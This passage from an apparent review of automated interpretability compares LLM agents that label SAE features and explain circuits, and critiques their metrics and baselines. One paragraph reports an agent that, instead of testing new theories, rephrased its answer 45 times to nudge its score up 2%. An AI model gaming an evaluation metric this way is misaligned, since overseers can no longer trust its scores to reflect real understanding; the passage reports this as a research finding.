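Generative accuracy rose in all twelve layers, by 29% to 458%. The layer that gained 458% started from a very low score, but the average across layers also nearly doubled, from 0.30 to 0.59. Predictive accuracy rose less, from an average of 0.64 to 0.71. Four layers gained more than 0.1, seven gained 0.05 or less, and one didn't change. With ten features per layer, a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be chance.

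Using GPT-5 on both sides matters because a stronger model can raise generative accuracy without any tests. In *SAEExplainer*'s experiments, GPT-5's one-shot labels scored 18 to 22 percentage points higher than Neuronpedia's default GPT-4o-mini labels in four of six layers, and the scores differed by about two points in the other two. SAGE's gain is in addition to any improvement from using a stronger model.

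### Does generative accuracy favour SAGE?

SAGE uses its turns to write a text from an explanation and check whether the text activates the feature. Generative accuracy repeats this process with new sentences, so SAGE's descriptions have in effect already passed a similar test. SAIA had a similar advantage in its final score.

The "can't" feature shows why the two scores can differ so much. Suppose a model writes ten sentences from the label "negative contractions" and uses "can't" in two of them. Only those two activate the feature, so generative accuracy is 0.2. Ten sentences written from the label "can't" would score 1. Predictive accuracy may be almost the same for both labels, because the held-out texts all activate the feature. Most of their contractions will be "can't", so either label leads the simulator to the right token. Generative accuracy is therefore better at detecting a label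 that is too broad, which is the mistake SAGE usually corrects.

Writing its own tests is a poor way for a model to check whether a label is too narrow. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine six images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that activates on pets.

| Label | Share of the label's images that activate the neuron | Share of activating images that the label covers |
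|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 |

Generative accuracy corresponds to the middle column, where "dog" scores as high as the correct answer. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on generative accuracy alone and suggest combining it with a measure of coverage on existing data, as Huang and colleagues did when they tested OpenAI's labels.

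A training example in *SAEExplainer* shows how this could matter. The model first described a feature as "references to naval ships and their specifications", which had a generative accuracy of 0. After two rounds of training on activations, it described the feature as shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, including cancelled ships. The new description scored 1, the maximum, but that score doesn't measure whether the feature also responds to American or Japanese ships.

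SAGE's predictive scores are some evidence that its descriptions didn't often become too narrow. If they had, the simulator would have missed activations in the held-out texts, especially the weaker ones, and predictive accuracy should have fallen in at least one layer, but it didn't fall in any. SAGE's descriptions are therefore probably better than one-shot labels, but by less than the near-doubling of generative accuracy suggests.

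The results for *SAEExplainer* also suggest that training on activating text helps most with similar tests. The first round of training on activations raised generative accuracy by 26% and a score for capturing the feature's activating inputs by 20 percentage points. A score for describing the feature's effect on the model's output rose by only 5 percentage points.

### Twenty-four prompts and seven metrics

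The FeatureExplainer can start from a user's label, an existing label, or one that its backbone writes from top-activating examples. For each candidate label, the backbone writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that shouldn't. The FeatureExplainer always requires these controls, whereas SAGE lets GPT-5 decide how many of its tests should try to produce no activation.

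Each candidate then gets seven scores:

- *Detection* and *fuzzing*, adapted from Delphi.
- *Surprisal*, which keeps the name of Delphi's score but here compares a language model's ratings of how well activating and non-activating texts fit the label.
- *Embedding similarity* between the label and the texts.
- *Coherence*, a language model's rating of how well the label captures the strongest examples.
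- The *p-value* of a t-test on the feature's activations, which indicates whether the predicted positives have reliably higher activations than the controls.
- *Cohen's d*, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation.

A formula ranks the candidates on each metric and averages the ranks. If r_m(h) is the rank of label h on metric m, the overall score is

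r̄(h) = (1/7) Σ r_m(h)

and the lowest value wins. The system also filters out any candidate that another one matches or beats on every metric. The backbone looks at the leader's weakest metrics and writes new candidates, which have to differ from the earlier ones. Poor detection, for example, suggests that the label is too broad.

The loop stops early if the same label stays on top for consecutive rounds, its average rank improves by less than 0.5, and new controls produce no further counterexamples. Otherwise it runs to a set limit, which was four rounds of revision in the main experiment.

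| Decision | SAGE | FeatureExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of tests | Mostly free, with limits on turns and reviews | Fixed: 12 positives and 12 controls |
| Content of the tests | Free | Free |
| Verdict on a label | GPT-5 chooses among four outcomes | A formula ranks the labels |
| Wording of the next label | Free | Free, but it must differ from earlier labels |
| When to stop | GPT-5's verdicts, up to a limit | Three fixed conditions, up to a limit |

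Neither backbone can add a feature ablation or a search of ordinary text for weaker activations partway through. The FeatureExplainer has an optional steering test, but its result doesn't count towards the ranking by default.

The best example is a feature in Gemma-2-2b whose one-shot label described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. Prompts written from that label gave a Cohen's d of zero, while prompts written from the revised label, informal French in discussions of technology, gave 2.53. The one-shot label included the topic of the texts but not their language.

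The full scores for this feature also show how unreliable a single batch of prompts can be. Two of the other revised labels use almost the same wording to describe informal French expressions and syntax in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. One had a d of 2.24. The other had a d of −0.72, which means that its control prompts activated the feature more than its positive prompts did. Most of this gap probably comes from the prompts.

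A more basic problem with the fuzzing score is that good labels should usually score low. As Marin-Llobet and Ferrando define it, software highlights one or two random tokens in an activating text, and a language model judges from the label whether those tokens are responsible for the activation. The score is the share of "yes" answers, but random tokens usually aren't responsible, so a good label should usually lead to "no". Three of the four revised French labels had a fuzzing score of zero.

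### Four chances against one

The main experiment compared a one-shot label for each feature with up to four revised labels, all written by the same backbone model. A revised label ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently outperforms one-shot labeling.

But the revised labels had up to four chances to come first and the one-shot label had one. If all five were equally good and luck decided the ranking, a revised label would win 80% of the time. The paper's breakdown by round gives the percentage of features for which each label won:

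| Backbone and layer | Features | One-shot | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |

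Claude's revised labels won for 50 of 60 features, compared with 48 expected by chance, and Gemini's won for 238 of 300, compared with 240 expected. GPT-4o mini's one-shot labels came first almost twice as often as the 20% expected by chance, so they were better than its typical revision. The paper reports no correction for the number of candidates.

The comparison also favours revision in another way, because the seven metrics that guide the changes also pick the winner.

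Revision may still help, because the 80% figure assumes five candidates and independent errors. The chance rate would be lower if some loops stopped early and produced fewer revised labels, or if the revised labels were so alike that their scores rose and fell together. Four identical labels with identical scores would amount to one candidate, and the chance rate would be 50%. The near-identical French labels had widely different scores, which suggests that the real rate is closer to 80%, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. A fairer experiment would have the backbone write five one-shot labels, then compare the best of them with the loop's best label on new prompts.

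Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also report that the improvement tends to appear in the first one or two rounds. Their breakdown of winning revisions by round doesn't clearly support this. The first two rounds produced slightly more than half of the winning revisions for Gemini, about what an even spread would give, and less than half for Claude and GPT-4o mini. Early rounds may still bring most of the improvement, since a later revision that only rewords a good label can win by luck. Scores for each round would test this better than a count of winners.

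### Rewording labels without new tests

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tracks scores by round, but its system revises labels without writing test texts. It explains neurons instead of SAE features. GPT-4o first writes a broad description from a neuron's top-activating texts and splits it into single conditions. Software groups similar conditions and picks a representative from each group. GPT-4o then receives the earlier wordings with their simulation scores and writes eight new versions, and the highest-scoring version goes into the next round.

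Across twelve layers of three models, five rounds raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. Scores rose steadily in the early rounds and levelled off after about five.

These gains are about as large as SAGE's average gain of 0.07 in predictive accuracy. The comparison is rough because the components and simulators differ, but it suggests that a label can predict activations better simply because a model tries many wordings and keeps the best one.

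NeuronScope's results have the same weakness as the FeatureExplainer's. Liu and colleagues compare the best of up to 40 rewritten versions with a single unrevised description, not with the best of 40 fresh descriptions. They also describe only one held-out set for scoring. If the final scores come from the same texts used to pick the best version, part of the gain is luck that wouldn't carry over to new text.

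### Tests on other features

Parkhamchuk and Payne got a less favourable result for self-written tests. They built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could write texts that should activate a feature, texts that shouldn't, pairs of texts that differ in one element, and texts meant to disprove its current explanation. On 27 features in Gemma-2-2b, its labels averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, while Delphi's one-shot labels, written by the same model, averaged 83.8%. Each method scored highest on 13 features.

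The tests corrected some labels. For example, Delphi had labelled one feature as responding to the word "on", but the agent found that it responds to nouns related to television. However, the agent also tended to optimise for the score. On one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds and then rephrased its answer 45 times, which raised the score by 2%. A simple script that tried several explanation strategies and kept the highest-scoring result did better than both the agent and Delphi.

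Part of the reason may be that detection and fuzzing score explanations higher when they are easy to apply to ordinary text, and seldom penalise ones that are too broad. Many labels also had no mistakes to correct. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked 50 of Delphi's labels by hand and found that 31 met their standards. Seven were too broad or too narrow and two were factually wrong, and new input texts could expose these faults. Another seven described the input for features that seemed to be about the model's output, and three were unclear or too long.

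Self-written tests may help most on difficult features. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports that agents that test their hypotheses on new sequences achieve 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing methods, but only on features that are hard to interpret. One feature that had seemed opaque turned out to activate on tokens that express conceptual parallelism.

Good counterexamples can also come from sources other than a model. For the "can't" feature, the search that Ma and colleagues use to find near misses would probably return sentences with "don't". But the search can only find sentences already in the collection, while a model can write a new one that separates two particular explanations.

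### Components with several meanings

SAGE tests its explanations separately and can accept more than one. For one Qwen feature, the final description gives two unrelated triggers, the word "amnesty" and a small group of words that includes "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but not "hamster" or "Amsterdam". Separate activation tests support each trigger.

The FeatureExplainer reports several meanings when at least two clearly different labels have enough support and none is better on every metric. It flagged one Gemma feature because "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" scored about equally well. The revised labels, which combined pharmacology with geometry and in some cases added Spanish word forms, ranked below both. Such a tie could mean that the feature has two meanings or that both labels are partly wrong.

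NeuronScope separates a neuron's meanings before it revises anything, and the number of meanings then stays fixed. Liu and colleagues report an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These numbers count groups of similar phrases, which can overlap. For one Llama neuron, the three final descriptions were the token "Rolla" (the name of a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution or event, and any town in the world, which includes the other two.

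All three systems normally start from texts that produce strong activations, so they may never consider a meaning that activates the component only weakly.

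## Does choosing its own experiments help a model explain circuits?

A model can test a label for an SAE feature just by writing a sentence and reading one activation. The role of an attention head in a circuit is harder to test, because it depends on where the head attends, what it writes to the residual stream and how later components use the result. An open agent loop might do well here because the investigator can choose among several kinds of experiment. Haklay and colleagues tested this by running the same language model in two systems. In one it chose its own experiments, and in the other it received a standard batch of results and answered in a single pass.

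### Six circuits, two systems

Researchers had already located and explained all six circuits and grouped their components by role. Both systems received the list of components, so neither had to find the circuit. The last column shows how many components are in the largest group.

| Task | What the model should do | Subject model | Components | Groups | In the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
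| IOI | Continue "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
| IOI | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-Than | Give a war that began in 1732 a later end year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms | Complete "CE" for "Chief Executive Officer" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Colored objects | Name the colour of one object from a list | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
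| Entity tracking | Say what is in Box F after reading what is in each box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

The agent's backbone, Claude Opus 4.1, studies one component at a time with four tools:

- *Attention patterns* list the tokens that a head attends to from a given position.
- The *logit lens* converts a component's output h straight into next-token probabilities, as if the model stopped there. The formula is p = softmax(W_U · LN(h)), where LN is the model's final rescaling step and W_U is the matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for each token.
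- *Activation patching* reports how the model's next-token probabilities change, and the agent can write both prompts itself.
- *Token positions* number the tokens in a prompt, so that the agent can aim the other tools at the right word.

Claude receives twenty task prompts, the token position to study, and attention and logit-lens results for ten of the prompts. It is instructed to start with attention patterns and the logit lens and then move on to patching, which is compulsory. Claude chooses the individual experiments within that outline, and it has to try its own prompts as well as the ones provided. On average it used 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. After describing every component, Claude groups the descriptions, one token position at a time, without running more experiments.

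The published log for head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers in the IOI circuit, shows how the agent, Claude, chooses its experiments. In the starting results, the head attends to the person who is not giving the gift, with 87% of its attention on "Ryan" when Kenneth is the giver. Claude lists five possible explanations, including that the head responds only to giving, that it picks out whoever is not acting, and that it favours names near the start. To distinguish between them, Claude writes prompts with other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), reverses the order of the names, adds a third person and patches the head.

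In the one-shot system, software applies the same tools to ten of the twenty prompts. For patching, it draws ten replacement prompts at random from the task's dataset. Claude receives all the results together and writes its description. This is a cleaner comparison than MAIA against MILAN because the two systems use the same backbone and the same kinds of evidence.

### Three scores and a tie

Haklay and colleagues scored both systems by how closely their explanations agreed with the published ones. For each description a system produced, a judge model, GPT-5, picked the published group description that fit it best.

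*Component functionality accuracy* is the share of components whose descriptions the judge matches to the right published group.

*Cluster functionality accuracy* does the same for the descriptions of whole groups. If the system produces m groups K₁ to K_m, the score is

(1/m) Σⱼ (1/|Kⱼ|) Σ_{c in Kⱼ} 1[ŷ(c) = y(c)]

where y(c) is the published group of component c, ŷ(c) is the group the judge picked, and the bracket counts 1 when they agree.

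*Component assignment accuracy* is the share of components that the system puts in the right group. An algorithm first pairs the system's groups with the published ones in the way that makes this share as large as possible. The score doesn't depend on the wording or on a judge.

Suppose the published groups are {A, B} and {C, D}, and a system produces {A, B, C} and {D} with correct descriptions. Three of the four components are in the right group, so assignment accuracy is 0.75. Cluster functionality accuracy weights each group equally regardless of size, so it is the average of 2/3 and 1, or 0.83.

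The researchers ran each component analysis three times per task and repeated the grouping five times for each run. Neither system consistently matched the human analyses, though both came fairly close. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system, with no consistent gain from its extra rounds.

The result suggests that choosing its own experiments doesn't help a model explain circuits, but that interpretation depends on the published explanations being right, the scores being fine enough to detect an improvement, and Claude not having known the answers already.

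### When the published answer is doubtful

Head 2.6 in Pythia-160M is labeled a previous-token head in published work. The agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern, so Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 examples of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is far more often than would happen by chance, so the label has some basis, but an agent could reasonably doubt it, and doing so would lower its score.

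The label comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), whose *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* followed circuits through the training of the Pythia models. To track the IOI circuit, they kept a head if it scored above 10% on a test for its supposed role and ablating it hurt performance. A rule like this can assign a head a role that it plays only some of the time. They also found that heads gain and lose roles during training. One head in Pythia-160M became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion.

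Entity tracking raises the same doubt on a larger scale. The published account describes 40 of the heads as *value fetchers*, which attend to the object in the queried box and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples, and only 12 attended most to the correct object in at least half of them. Head 15.5 fits the description well. It attended most to the correct object in 90% of cases, and its output never pointed to a wrong one. Head 24.5 attended most to the correct object in 17% of cases, and its output pointed to a wrong one in 66%.

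The patching results fit the published label better. If a head made the correct answer less likely, replacing its output should make that answer more likely. For each of the 40 heads, replacing the output raised the correct object's probability by a percentage point or more in at most 18% of examples. Some of these heads may be weak or irregular fetchers, or may help in some other way. Either way, a single description of all 40 heads is a poor standard for judging an explanation of one of them.

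Errors in the published labels could hide an advantage for the agent if its experiments lead it away from wrong labels more often than a standard batch of experiments does. But both systems noticed the irregular value fetchers, so there is no sign that this happened often enough to explain the tie.

### A coarse test

The judge chooses from two to seven descriptions, and the right choice may require very little evidence. In the Greater-Than circuit, one published group contains all the attention heads and the other contains all the MLP layers, so a system can identify the right group from the component's type alone. In entity tracking, a system that described every head as a value fetcher would score 63% on component functionality.

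The token position is another clue. In the IOI circuit, only the previous-token heads work at the word after the first "John". Both systems have this information before they interpret any result.

A coarse test also doesn't reward detail. In its final description of head 9.9, the agent reports that the head responds to human names but not to companies or planets, that it favours the first-mentioned person when there are several candidates, and that removing its contribution lowers the right name's probability by 0.08 to 0.16. The one-shot system describes the same head as copying the name of the person who isn't acting. A judge would presumably match both descriptions to "name mover", so the agent's additional experiments wouldn't raise its score.

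Some of the detail may be wrong, and the judge would overlook that too. Because patching did not transfer specific names, the agent concludes that head 9.9 carries information about position and structure instead of a name's identity. This is hard to reconcile with the agent's own logit-lens result, in which the head's output promotes one particular name with a probability near 1, and with the published account, in which the head copies the name. The patch may have failed to transfer names only because the other name movers were still supplying the original name.

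Haklay and colleagues regard the agent's process as a key advantage over the one-shot system. The agent proposes rival explanations and tries to disprove them with prompts such as "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to". Their scores compare only final answers, so the agent gets no credit for this process. But a good process matters mainly because it should lead to better explanations, and scoring the process alone would not show that it does. A more useful test would check the additional claims, for example by measuring head 9.9 on new sentences about companies.

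### Had Claude already read the answers?

The IOI circuit is among the best-known results in the field, and Claude's training data probably included many discussions of it. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the circuit from memory, with no tools or web access, it gave layer and head numbers for five of the six published groups. It named all 16 heads in those groups and added only two others, both in the group that detects repeated names.

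GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit, though less accurately. It correctly listed two of the three main name movers, but described head 10.7 as lowering the score of the wrong name, whereas in the published account the head lowers the score of the right one.

Little of this is visible in ordinary use. Claude never mentioned during an investigation that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's vocabulary, though the one-shot description of head 9.9 used the phrase "name mover". Both systems also made mistakes on IOI, even though their backbone could recite most of the answer. Someone who saw only the descriptions and the imperfect scores could easily conclude that Claude had worked everything out from the evidence.

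Claude can also guess how a circuit works without recognising it. Each time the researchers asked about the entity-tracking circuit, Claude replied that it did not recognise the circuit. It then suggested that early heads bind each object to its box, middle heads store the pairing, and late heads look up the queried box and copy its contents. This broadly matches the published mechanism. Researchers have described only a few roles in such circuits, and a model that has learned them can often infer from the task alone which ones the circuit needs.

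If Claude can recall or guess most of the answer before it sees any results, better experiments can improve the score only slightly, which would tend to produce a tie.

### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the tool results on the GPT-2 IOI task. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

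(1 − α) · original result + α · shuffled result

At α = 0 Claude gets the real results, and at α = 1 it gets only shuffled ones. The researchers tried seven values of α, with three random seeds for each. Both systems' component scores dropped little until α passed 0.7, then fell substantially.

Claude's instructions include the head's layer and number, so it could in principle recall what it knows about head 9.9 and ignore the results. If it did only that, shuffling the results would make no difference, so the fall rules out this simplest form of memorisation.

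The flat stretch up to 0.7 is harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 0.87 of its attention on "Ryan" and the shuffle moves that figure to "house". At α = 0.7, the attention on "Ryan" is 0.3 × 0.87 = 0.26 and the attention on "house" is 0.7 × 0.87 = 0.61. This result is misleading on its own. But if each prompt has its own shuffle, the 0.61 lands on a different kind of word every time, while the person who isn't acting always gets at least 0.26. A careful reader of ten such results could still find the pattern. Haklay and colleagues accept that Claude may have done this or may have filled the gaps from memory.

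The fall above 0.7 also doesn't rule out that memory helped when the evidence was clean. Knowing the published circuit could help Claude recognise a name mover from a clear attention pattern, and shuffling would remove that pattern. The instructions tell Claude to use only the experimental results, so if it follows them, it will base its conclusions on the scrambled data even if it remembers a better answer.

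A direct comparison would score the descriptions Claude writes before it sees any results. Fully shuffled results are not a substitute, because misleading evidence may do more harm than no evidence. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026), which addresses the same problem in explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning, proposes a similar baseline in which a model would attempt the task from a description alone, with its score reported beside the others. The difference between that score and a system's score would show how much the experiments contributed.

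### Swapping heads to test the groups

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that doesn't require a published explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should change the model's output very little.

Each head has two sets of weights that researchers can exchange separately. The *KQ circuit* (for key and query) determines which tokens the head attends to, and the *OV circuit* (for output and value) determines what it writes to the residual stream. After each exchange, software compares the model's new next-token probabilities with the original ones, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

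dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ ( √JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂) )

averaged over 40 task prompts.

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) had already measured distances between heads in the language model BERT by comparing the tokens they attend to. By that measure, a name mover and a negative name mover look alike, because both attend to the right name. But the name mover raises that name's score and the negative name mover lowers it, so exchanging their OV weights should change the output a great deal.

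The *silhouette score* turns the distances into a grade for a whole grouping. If a is a head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group, the head's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 scores 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

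The table compares the published groups, the two systems' groups and random groups of similar sizes. It omits Greater-Than because all its attention heads belong to a single published group, which leaves nothing to compare that group with.

| Circuit | Random | Published | Agent, average | One-shot, average | Agent, best | One-shot, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
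| IOI, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

On average, both systems did much better than chance and worse than the human experts. The agent was ahead on the two IOI circuits and the one-shot system was slightly ahead on the other three, but most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The two systems therefore tie again on a score that doesn't depend on human labels, which makes it less likely that bad labels alone produced the earlier tie.

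The agent's best groupings scored higher than the published groups on three circuits, but these are the highest scores from many attempts, and luck accounts for some of the margin. A researcher can pick out the best grouping without knowing the right answer, which is useful only if tighter groups also tend to be more accurate. Haklay and colleagues checked this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The τ between tightness and agreement with the published groups was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2, 0.32 to 0.51 for three other circuits, and only 0.03 for Pythia. The low value for Pythia may be partly because four of its seven published groups contain a single head and so have no internal distances to measure.

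Even a perfect silhouette score would not show that the descriptions are right, because a system could sort the heads correctly, call the name movers induction heads, and get the same score. Swapping two heads that barely affect the output also makes little difference, whether or not they do the same job. Haklay and colleagues present the swap test as a proof of concept. Other scores based on the subject model's behaviour also have faults. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits found by ACDC and reports that a faithfulness score based on KL divergence gave the worse circuit the better score in 20.6% of pairs.

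### How much freedom did the agent have?

The agent can choose what to test but can't build a new kind of test. In the IOI circuit, for example, the *S-inhibition heads* stop the name movers from attending to the repeated name. To observe this directly, a researcher has to disable an S-inhibition head and see where the name movers then attend, and Tigges and colleagues did a check of this kind in Pythia. The agent can't do this because its patching tool returns only changes in the model's predictions and its attention tool works only on unmodified runs. MAIA can combine its tools in Python programs, but this agent can only call functions one by one. It also studies each head separately, so it can't use what it finds about one head when it investigates the next.

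The standard batch already contained most of the information needed to score well. The published descriptions concern what a head does on the task's own prompts, and the one-shot system had attention, logit-lens and patching results for ten of those prompts. The agent instead spent much of its effort testing whether the head's role extends to other verbs, other sentence structures and things that aren't people. Similarly, once GPT-4 had starting examples for the FIND functions, further experiments helped it only with the kind of function that can have exceptions.

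The tie is reasonable evidence that a strong model can explain a circuit from a standard batch of results when someone has already located the circuit, the prompts follow a template, and the list of possible roles is short and familiar. It is weak evidence about circuits whose roles nobody has described, because Claude could not rely on recall and a programmer would not know which results to include in the batch.

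## Does a free agent do better than one held to fixed stages?

Haklay and colleagues found that an agent tied with a one-shot system on circuits whose published explanations the underlying language model could partly reproduce from memory. Khan and colleagues made recall much harder by using small artificial circuits, and compared two systems that can both run experiments. HYVE, their staged loop, has to observe each component, state a hypothesis and test it with an intervention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got the same task but could investigate in any way.

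### Circuits built from known programs

AgenticInterpBench is a benchmark of 84 small transformers, each of which carries out a simple program on a sequence of tokens. One flags spam keywords, and another multiplies every number in a list by the list's length. A third, `frac_prevs`, gives the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so it turns c, x, a into 0, 1/2, 1/3.

Each of these models starts as a program written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLP layers can do. A compiler called Tracr converts the program into transformer weights. InterpBench, an earlier collection, contains a new transformer trained for each program and a record of which component corresponds to which step of the program. Khan and colleagues used these records to tag each of the 163 components and describe it in one sentence.

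| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects whether the current token has some property | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention | 11 |

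InterpBench is public, so a backbone may have seen some of its programs. But Khan and colleagues wrote the component descriptions for this study and left out InterpBench's two versions of the IOI task. No landmark paper discusses the heads of `frac_prevs`.

A system can still take two shortcuts. It can guess a component's tag from its type, since answering "mapper" for every MLP layer and "aggregator" for every head would be right for 104 of the 163 components (64%). It can also guess the task from the sample inputs and outputs it receives. For example, seeing c, x, a become 0, 1/2, 1/3 may be enough to work out the rule without looking inside the model.

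### HYVE at work on one circuit

The `frac_prevs` circuit has two components. The MLP in layer 0 marks each token as "x" or not. Head 1.2 then attends equally to every position so far, which averages the marks. If mᵢ is 1 when token i is "x" and 0 otherwise, the head's output at position t is

(1/t) Σ mᵢ, for i = 1 to t

For c, x, a the marks are 0, 1, 0, and the average at the third position is 1/3.

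With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its backbone, HYVE investigated the MLP as follows:

1. *Observe.* Claude wrote code to record the MLP's output on different tokens. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the output for any other token, while the outputs for the other tokens were within 0.07 of each other.
2. *Hypothesise.* Claude proposed that the MLP is a yes-or-no detector for "x" that works the same way at every position. HYVE's instructions ask for a claim that a test could refute, covering what the component computes, where, and what it contributes to later components.
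3. *Validate.* Claude planned an intervention and wrote down the result that the hypothesis predicts. It then replaced the MLP's output at an "x" with its output at a "c", and did the reverse. The normalised effects were 0.97 and 0.99, so the model behaved almost exactly as if the token itself had changed.
4. *Decide.* Claude had to answer "support" or "refute", and it chose "support". Ambiguous results count as refutations, and a refuted hypothesis sends HYVE back to step 2 with a note of what went wrong.

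HYVE allows three hypotheses per component and five attempts to run code in each stage. If the third hypothesis also fails, HYVE keeps it as a tentative explanation and moves on. After the last component, the backbone assigns the tags and describes the task as a whole. Here Claude tagged the MLP as an indicator and described the task correctly.

Head 1.2 is harder. In one description, HYVE correctly identifies that the head computes the running fraction, but wrongly adds that it attends mostly to positions with an "x". If the head put 80% of its attention on the "x" in c, x, a, its output would be 0.8 instead of 0.33. One validation plan for this head replaces its output with an average and checks whether the damage varies with the running fraction. Khan and colleagues rate the plan as only partly sound, because it can show that the head is needed but not whether it attends equally to all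 positions or favors those with an "x". Inspecting the attention weights would show which it does.

### Four backbones

The scores in the table run from 0 to 1. A description scores 0.5 if it captures the main role but is vague or wrong in a detail. Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score the component and task descriptions, and the lower score counts. Their scores agreed well with those of human raters.

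| Backbone | Correct tags | Component descriptions | Task descriptions | Code that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because a system could get 0.64 from component types alone. Qwen's 0.67 is barely above that, and Claude's 0.79 is 15 points above it. Component descriptions are a better measure because a system can't get them right just by knowing that a component is an MLP. Even the best backbone got less than 60% of the available marks for these descriptions, on circuits that average two components each.

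Both judges are also among the backbones being compared, which could bias the scores. Khan and colleagues found that the two judges ranked the four backbones in the same order on task descriptions. A full run over the 84 circuits cost about $148 with Claude, $77 with GPT-5.4 and $34 with Gemini.

### Where the investigations break down

Khan and colleagues read the logs for 17 components to find the stage at which each backbone went wrong. They scored each hypothesis from 0 to 2 for how well it followed from the backbone's own observations, and each validation plan on the same scale for whether it would test the hypothesis.

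| Backbone | Hypothesis follows from observations | Plan tests the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The three stronger backbones rarely proposed anything that their observations didn't support, but Qwen often added unsupported details. For example, one HYVE run on the circuit that flags spam keywords found that the MLP had high, stable activations and that a few neurons accounted for most of them. The hypothesis was that the MLP detects spam patterns specific to each position by combining features from earlier tokens. Neither the observation nor the test involved earlier tokens. The test patched the MLP at the spam words and ablated one neuron, and the predicted drop in performance would happen under almost any account of what the MLP does.

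The marks for plans are less reliable than the marks for descriptions. Two human raters agreed only moderately about which plans were sound, and with 17 components the gap between Gemini and Claude could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4's lead is better supported, because the model also came first when the judge models marked every plan in the benchmark.

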